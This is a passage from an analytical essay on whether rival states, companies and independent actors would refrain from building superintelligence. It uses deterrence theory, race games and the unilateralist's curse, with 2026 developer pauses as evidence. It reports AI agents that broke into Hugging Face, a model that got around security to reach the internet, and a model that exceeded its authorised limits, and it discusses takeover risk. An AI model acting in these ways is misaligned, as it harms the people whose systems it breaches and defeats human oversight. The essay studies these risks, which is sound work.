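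Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead in AI would let one state dominate another. A state whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale of capability might dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. Larger leads are hard to keep while rivals can steal models. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level 5 withstands the best-resourced state attackers. A state would also need factories and time to turn a lead in software into weapons.

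An intelligence explosion could open a large lead before anyone stole or copied the leader's models. But the faster it went, the harder it would be to control. Hendrycks and colleagues, who take the military promise of superintelligence seriously, write that if people start a full-throttle explosion, losing control is "highly likely and the default". The West Point argument therefore works only if an explosion can be fast enough to leave China behind but slow enough for American engineers to control. It is far from clear that such a speed exists.

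Governments can want a lead for defence, which is a more modest and more believable motive than world domination. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their models are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. Like the commercial motive, this is a reason to make each small improvement even if nobody is aiming at superintelligence. It also depends on what the rival has, so it would weaken if the rival stopped as well.

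### How military logic could favour stopping

A government that believes AI+ would give its owner a decisive advantage also has a reason to stop a rival from building it. States have considered such prevention before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

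Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their own strategy on this motive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it, since the rival could either use it to impose its will or lose control and endanger everyone. They expect the threatened state to try to disable the project before it is complete, covertly if possible and by open force as a last resort. Large data centres are hard to protect, and burying them would add years of construction and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Each power can therefore expect a bid for superintelligence to fail and has little reason to begin one. The three call this situation mutual assured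 AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

MAIM would produce a collective refusal even if no one were disinclined to build. Each power might very much want to be the only one with superintelligence, and object only to the other's project. Together, these objections would stop both projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default and states only have to recognise it. They reject a voluntary moratorium because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force, and because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024. They argue that China could easily observe the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed.

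Deterrence would still have to be maintained, so Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also propose formal understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

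They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. It would postpone superintelligence while states developed ways to inspect each other's projects and eventually to proceed more safely. A refusal has to last for centuries to defeat Chalmers's forecast, so even if MAIM worked as they hope, it would only delay superintelligence unless something more permanent replaced it.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

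A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack because some of its weapons survive. The loser of a race to superintelligence may have no such second strike, as the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes. A state that relies on MAIM must therefore act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the chips inside are computing.

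The problem grows with time because better algorithms and chips reduce the size of the facility a project needs, and developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might slow progress for a while but probably could not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a facility's code without revealing its secrets, though they call the idea speculative.

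Even a state with perfect information would have to decide what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. A company could move from assisted to autonomous research by automating one task at a time. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines would be effective, and even supporters saw difficulties. One participant said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An ill-defined line is worse in a system of deterrence than in a domestic regulation, because one power could cross it without knowing, and the other could attack a business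 that posed no threat.

The threat also has to be believable between two countries with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, especially while policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think a state might take the risk if its rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. By then there might be little time to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that strong cybersecurity could defeat milder interference, leaving a state to choose between open attack and giving in. If the attack led to nuclear war, superintelligence might not appear, but the cause would be what Chalmers calls a situational defeater.

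### American and Chinese policy in late 2026

American leaders talk much as the West Point group did. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, President Donald Trump said on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general, and Trump had earlier said the same thing about "AI". His remark shows that he wants to lead in AI, but not that he wants or expects AI++.

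Trump has also opposed slowing down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, he rejected "anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports, though he added that "we have to watch it". He told a reporter he was open to "reasonable" regulation unless it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". That objection is commercial and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

His government's actions are less consistent. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. But Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200 chip under licence. Rendall and colleagues see the earlier loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US has not consistently raced. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI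 and drones, neither of which requires superintelligence.

The two governments are also talking to each other. At the May summit, they agreed to open an official dialogue on AI but signed no framework, The Next Web reported. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, the agenda had narrowed to three risks, including loss of control. In September, the two sides agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

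According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By contrast, both the White House statement and an official Chinese summary recorded a similar promise in 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

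The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described the November meeting more generally. According to its account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Taken literally, that would rule out any superintelligence that people could not control, but Xi did not draw this conclusion, and his statement does not limit what China may build. Neither does the military understanding, since a country could keep people in charge of every attack and still build AI++. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

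The incident channel could be more useful for deterrence, since it might help one side learn whether the other had attacked it or merely lost control of an AI agent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

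## Race dynamics between rivals

Commercial and military incentives explain why someone would want to build superintelligence. Race dynamics might lead two rivals to build it even if both would prefer that neither did, because each expects the other to build it.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and to go ahead even if every government in the world were terrified of the result. He argued that any advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom that forbids the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. Vinge called the singularity an inevitable consequence of humans' "natural competitiveness"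 and of what technology makes possible, though he thought people could still influence how it began.

Vinge's argument works best against a ban in a single country. If a ban bound everyone able to build the machine, there would be no "someone else" to build it. Vinge imagines that all governments are afraid, but he doesn't consider what would happen if they acted on that fear together. His description of the machine also weakens his case. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine I. J. Good had imagined would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. A machine that is nobody's tool gives nobody an advantage over a competitor, so competition explains why rivals would take the final step only if they don't recognise that step or don't share Vinge's view of who would be in control afterwards.

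### A game with two players

A small game, offered as an illustration with made-up numbers, shows when rivals who fear the result would build anyway. Two rivals, A and B, each decide once whether to build superintelligence or abstain, without knowing what the other has decided. If both abstain, each gets 0. The winner of a race gets V and the loser gets −V. A rival that builds alone is sure to win, and if both build, each has an even chance. A catastrophe costs both of them D, whoever built the machine. If anyone builds, the probability of catastrophe is p, and for now it is the same with one builder as with two. A's expected payoffs are:

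A builds, B abstains: (1 − p)V − pD

both abstain: 0

both build: −pD

A abstains, B builds: −(1 − p)V − pD

When both build, A's equal chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the expected cost of a catastrophe.

If B abstains, A gains by building only if (1 − p)V is greater than pD, or in other words if

p < V / (V + D)

With V = 10 and D = 90, the threshold is 10 percent. The table gives A's payoffs for one risk below the threshold and one above it.

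| Choices | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A builds, B abstains | 5 | −10 |
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| A abstains, B builds | −14 | −26 |

At a risk of 5 percent, A does better by building, regardless of what B does. If B abstains, A gets 5 by building and 0 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets −4.5 by building and −14 by abstaining. The same is true of B, so both build and get −4.5 each, although both would have got 0 by abstaining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to abstain would not hold on its own, because either rival could gain 5 by breaking it while the other kept it. A penalty of more than 5 for building would remove that temptation.

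At a risk of 20 percent, neither rival wants to build if the other abstains. Mutual abstention is therefore stable without a penalty, but it requires each rival to trust the other. If A expects B to build, A should build too, since its payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it abstains. Building in response improves A's payoff by (1 − p)V, so it is the best response at any risk short of certainty. One builder is enough to bring the whole risk, so by abstaining A would only give up its chance of winning. Games of this kind, with one good and one bad stable outcome, are called stag hunts.

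The amount of trust required depends on the risk. A should abstain if it thinks the probability that B will abstain is greater than

(1 − p)V / (pD)

The more dangerous both rivals believe superintelligence to be, the less they have to trust each other. The trust required falls from 100 percent when p is 10 percent to 44 percent when p is 20 percent and 11 percent when p is 50 percent.

Hostility raises the trust that A needs before it will refrain from building. Suppose A thinks that losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe, so that the harm from losing is 90 instead of 10. If its rival isn't building, A can't lose the race, so it still prefers not to build when the risk of catastrophe is above 10 percent. But at a risk of 20 percent, A must now be 80 percent confident that its rival won't build, up from 44 percent. A government that dreads its rival's victory may therefore not want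 to start a race but still enter one on a fairly weak suspicion that its rival is building.

This changes if a second builder raises the risk, perhaps because rivals in a hurry take less care than a builder with no competition. If the risk is 20 percent with one builder and more than about 29 percent with two, A does better to abstain whether or not B builds, so A doesn't have to trust B. If the risk is only 5 percent with one builder and more than about 16 percent with two, each rival wants to build if the other abstains and to abstain if the other builds. This is the game of chicken, in which the advantage goes to whoever starts first and makes it obvious that they will not stop.

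Vinge's claim therefore holds in only some of these games: when the risk seems low, when trust is missing, or when one more builder adds little to the danger. If rivals disagree about the risk, one confident rival is enough to start the race. For example, if A puts the risk at 20 percent and B puts it at 5 percent, B builds regardless, and A, knowing this, builds as well.

### Cutting corners to win

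The game treats p as fixed, but developers can lower it by taking more care, which usually takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so adding safety slows a team down. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

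A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards another team's success as no better than a catastrophe. A high μ means skill matters more to the outcome than cutting corners does.

The teams' best choices depend on what they know:

no team knows any capability: s = μ / (ne)

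each team knows only its own: s = c / (ne − e + 1)

every team knows all of them: the winner's s = Δ / e

Here Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second-best team, and s cannot exceed 1. The first formula shows why extra teams are dangerous. A team's own care makes a difference only if that team wins, which happens less often when there are more teams. The cost of care, in lost chances of winning, does not shrink in the same way. With μ = 3 and e = 1, the formulas give these average probabilities of catastrophe:

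| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this example. A team that doesn't know how capable it is chooses a middling level of care, while a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes very little care in a close race. Extra teams can reduce the risk slightly when enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of a few and can therefore be more careful.

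The model concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, so it does not justify rivals withholding all information from each other. In a stag hunt, A needs to know whether B has stopped, and knowing this makes it easier for A to abstain.

The model also reveals little about refusal, because every team in it races. A team can choose perfect safety but cannot stay out of the race, and it has no reason to want to, since a perfectly careful winner faces no risk. The model measures how much care teams take under competition, which matters for abstention only because it affects the risk. If competition raises the probability of catastrophe from 5 to 20 percent, the two-player game above changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and rivals who would have built regardless now have a reason to stop together.

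### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a paper about the United States and China, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race look attractive also make it self-defeating. Two of their reasons are familiar from the military debate. A rival that expects superintelligence to be decisive has a motive to go to war before the project succeeds, and haste makes losing control more likely. They add that a government with overwhelming military power might no longer have to answer to its own citizens, so a democracy that won the race could lose the democratic government it was trying to protect.

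Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, in which each should prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Whether they are right depends on the size of the dangers. An American official who thinks superintelligence will be decisive, but puts the chance of losing control of it at 2 percent and the chance of war no higher, could accept the paper's logic and still think the country should build it. The argument is more effective against someone who claims that superintelligence is powerful enough to overturn the nuclear balance, yet expects an ordinary level of risk from developing it. Even that person would still face a dilemma, because rivals who both want to stop can both end up building if they don't trust each other.

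Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, objected to the arms race comparison in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for *Time*. She argues that one side can come out ahead in an arms race, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by walking carefully. The danger is that someone will sprint, thinking that he can do it more carefully than his neighbour and that his neighbour might sprint anyway.

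Grace lists facts that determine whether hurrying makes sense, including how much one party improves everyone's safety by slowing down, how much danger each additional racer adds, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. These correspond roughly to p, V and D in the game, and some values of them do produce an arms race, so her title claims more than her argument proves. But her argument shows that people who call AI an arms race have assumed particular values, often without saying so.

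### Pauses and pledges from February to October 2026

If race dynamics are what keeps the leading developers building, they should be reluctant to stop alone and eager for rules that also bind their rivals. Their conduct is therefore a partial test of this explanation.

In February, Anthropic weakened its main promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts, which is that when rivals' progress is public, the leader takes care in proportion to its lead. The change also makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the danger is greatest under the paper's model.

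Anthropic held back a product that spring. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company delayed Mythos, then its most advanced model, by four months for the sake of safety. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei said Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Anthropic had already trained the model, so the delay kept it from customers for a while but did not stop the company from having a powerful system.

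OpenAI's pauses followed failures involving its own models. In July, a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

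Read strictly, the two-player game implies that OpenAI should not have stopped while its rivals were still building. But the game models only one decision, while a developer makes hundreds. A pause of a few weeks slightly lowers the chance of winning, and the reduction in risk may outweigh that loss, particularly if the company's own agents have just attacked another business. OpenAI's restraint is thus compatible with a strong wish to win. It shows that competition does not force a developer to ignore every danger, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the developer would give up the goal.

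On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole AI industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

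Competition between companies and between countries shapes Amodei's plan. Independent evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each company and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but it did not commit alone to a general limit on speed. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He noted that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

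Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and he supported giving access to independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, also endorsed the idea, while President Trump was sceptical. Such endorsements require little of the people who make them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises both companies for admitting evaluators but finds that they have not provided the full access they promised, since they also have trade secrets to protect. If so, competition has already weakened the measure meant to let rivals trust each other.

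### The essays of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. According to the paragraph of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the reasons were to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size over China.

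Anthropic has delayed training its latest AI model over safety concerns, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are to follow (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*). But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledged that this research will make up for part of the lost time.

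Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait, of about 60 to 90 days, on every developer whose new model is significantly more powerful. UA.News reports that he compares such waits to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. In terms of Chalmers's argument, the waits lengthen the interval between generations but don't end the series. If a generation would otherwise take a year, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to it.

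In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also explains why he will not stop AI development altogether. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that this was impossible.

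Only the worry about authoritarian states is an argument from race dynamics. The other two reasons would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, he is in a stag hunt, and a verified agreement could change his choice. If not, he prefers building even when everyone else would stop, and the race is only one of his reasons. Many people who defend building as a response to competition could usefully answer the same question.

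Amodei would reject the two-player game's fixed probability of catastrophe. He writes that the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that people are wrong to imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". It therefore matters to him who the developers are. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, reconstructs the reasoning with rough figures. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. Then Anthropic would make things worse by quitting alone.

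The calculation assumes that a competitor will certainly build if Anthropic quits. If quitting might lead everyone to stop, and that is also a good outcome, then quitting becomes the better choice once the chance of a general halt exceeds 50 percent. Few people would put the chance that high for a single company acting alone. A harder problem is that every developer can make the same calculation in its own favour. If two companies each put their own risk at 5 percent and the other's at 40 percent, each has a reason to build even if the other abstains, though the average of their estimates is well above the 10 percent threshold. They cannot both be the more careful one, and the crowd in Grace's example falls through the ice in the same way.

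Anthropic answers that its presence makes its competitors more careful, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he admits that this method works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence also induces others to race, and he considers its safety standards far too low to make up for that. In the models above, how carefully to build is a separate choice from whether to build. A race to the top can make the companies that build more careful while also making each of them certain that the others are building, which in a stag hunt removes the reason to abstain.

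A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor what the model is doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and it thinks every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

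This comes closer to a refusal than anything Amodei wrote. It is hard to see how people could monitor or understand a system as far above them as Chalmers's AI++. A strict limit on the gap would permit AI+ and forbid AI++. But the proposed limit moves upwards, so it would delay AI++ only until someone judged the safeguards sufficient. The same essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It also says that commercial competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power.

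Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

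OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity results, although they are commercially sensitive. By the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*, such figures could make a close race more dangerous, because each competitor could see how much caution it would have to give up to keep up. Publishing them would help if they triggered a limit that everyone had to obey. Without an agreed limit, the results mostly help OpenAI's competitors judge how fast they need to progress.

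### Whether the developers have refused anything

People outside Anthropic cannot easily tell whether the November delay was a sacrifice. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A third commenter replies that a whistleblower would probably expose a false public claim.

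Some evidence supports the company. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month". The blogger behind Tech Trenches is hostile to Anthropic, but even he believes it rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. He also observes that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models ten days before its stock-market debut.

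Investors did not seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. This is weak evidence that the delay did the company little harm, because a major index was adding Anthropic that day and index funds had to buy the shares. The length of the delay is better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old rate.

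According to UA.News, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. A leading company does gain if everyone slows down while it is ahead. But a company that sincerely feared a race would also ask for common rules, so the request alone isn't evidence of either motive. The details of the proposed rules are better evidence. Amodei's proposals would let regulators block his own company's models, and he opposes letting companies use compliance to shield themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI's essay leaves open how rules would be enforced.

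Business Standard describes both companies as asking for a system in which safety does not depend on individual developers choosing to slow down. Race theory predicts that they would make this request and keep building while they wait for an answer, and their conduct in 2026 fits both predictions. But it fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the people in charge want to build superintelligence and would like more time to do it safely. The two explanations differ only about what the companies would do if a law stopped their competitors as well, and neither company has yet faced such a law.

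None of the measures of 2026 is a refusal that would defeat Chalmers's forecast. His forecast leaves room for centuries of delay, and the delays to training lasted weeks or ended when the company that imposed them was satisfied. Anthropic has instead promised to stop if it comes to believe that it cannot build AI safely, and OpenAI has promised to give up superintelligence if the only way to build it means surrendering human control. Each company currently judges for itself whether its condition has been met, and would lose its place in the race if it decided that the condition had been met.

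## Many independent actors

A law that stopped Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop everyone else who could build superintelligence. Everyone able to build it would have to refuse, so refusal may well fail even if nearly all of them are reluctant and none feels pressure from a rival.

Let p be the chance that any one actor goes ahead and n the number of actors able to. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one builds is

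P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five actors, 88 percent with 20 and 99.5 percent with 50.

The requirement is stricter over the centuries that a refusal must last to defeat Chalmers's forecast. If the actors decide afresh every decade for 300 years, p must be at most about 0.5 percent per decade with five actors, or 0.05 percent with 50, for an even chance that nobody ever builds. The arithmetic is sound, so the argument's strength depends on the sizes of p and n and on whether the actors decide independently.

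### Mistakes and differences in aims

An actor might go ahead because it underestimates the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen even in a group whose members all mean well and judge correctly on average. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each estimates its value separately. Some will guess too high and others too low. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated. The name "unilateralist's curse" alludes to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

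One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but one person was enough to give the country its most reviled pest.

In the paper's model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful, and each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one actor wrongly thinks the step is worth taking is p = 1 − F(−V). With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, the model gives these chances that at least one actor goes ahead:

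| True value of the step | One actor | Five actors | 20 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 68% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 6.5% |

The curse is strong when the harm is about as large as a typical error and weak when the harm is obvious. Informed people disagree so widely about superintelligence that the first row is probably more realistic than the last, but better evidence could change that.

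Well-meaning actors can also protect themselves once they know about the curse. An actor about to go ahead should infer from the others' inaction that they probably made lower estimates. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A majority vote also works, because the decision then depends on the middle estimate instead of the highest. If the true value is −1, a majority of five actors would wrongly approve the step about 3 percent of the time, compared with a 58 percent chance that at least one would act alone.

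The result of a vote depends on who votes, though. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a step was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. Most of those who can train the most advanced AI models set out to gain that ability, so a vote among them would be biased towards building. For the same reason, p is probably higher for them than for people chosen at random. Deferring to national laws doesn't solve the problem either, because the most optimistic nation can then decide for the rest. The curse can even work against a refusal, because if a treaty needs every party to ratify it, the party with the lowest opinion of it can block it.

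A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the original paper's concession that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection concerns whether acting alone is harmful, not whether it is rare, so it doesn't weaken the prediction that someone will build superintelligence.

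The curse also doesn't cover actors who understand the danger but want something else. They might want money or power, or even welcome the replacement of humans by machines. Chalmers thinks most people would regard that replacement as bad for themselves, but he sees a case that it would be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He also imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed to destroy the planet and, until it succeeds, to create ever more intelligent systems with the same goal.

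Persuasion and shared evidence can lower p for actors who are mistaken, but may not deter these others. Proof that superintelligence would be powerful could even make it more attractive to them. Stopping them would require active prevention or a change in what they stand to gain.

### Whether the actors are independent

The leading developers depend on many of the same companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owns some of its shares. The developers also respond to the same evidence, as OpenAI and Amodei did after the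 attack on Hugging Face.

Such connections can greatly reduce the chance that somebody builds. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a common law and common evidence hold everyone back, leaving each actor with only a 1 percent chance of going ahead. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, these restraints fail and each actor has a 91 percent chance. Any given actor still has a 10 percent chance overall, as before. But the failures now tend to happen together, so more of the remaining cases are ones in which everyone refuses:

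| Number of actors | At least one builds, if independent | At least one builds, if restrained together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 14% |
| 20 | 88% | 26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 46% |

The calculation keeps each actor's overall chance at 10 percent, but shared influences can also raise that chance. A cloud provider earns more when all its tenants build. A flawed safety test that every developer trusted could convince them all at once that superintelligence was safe.

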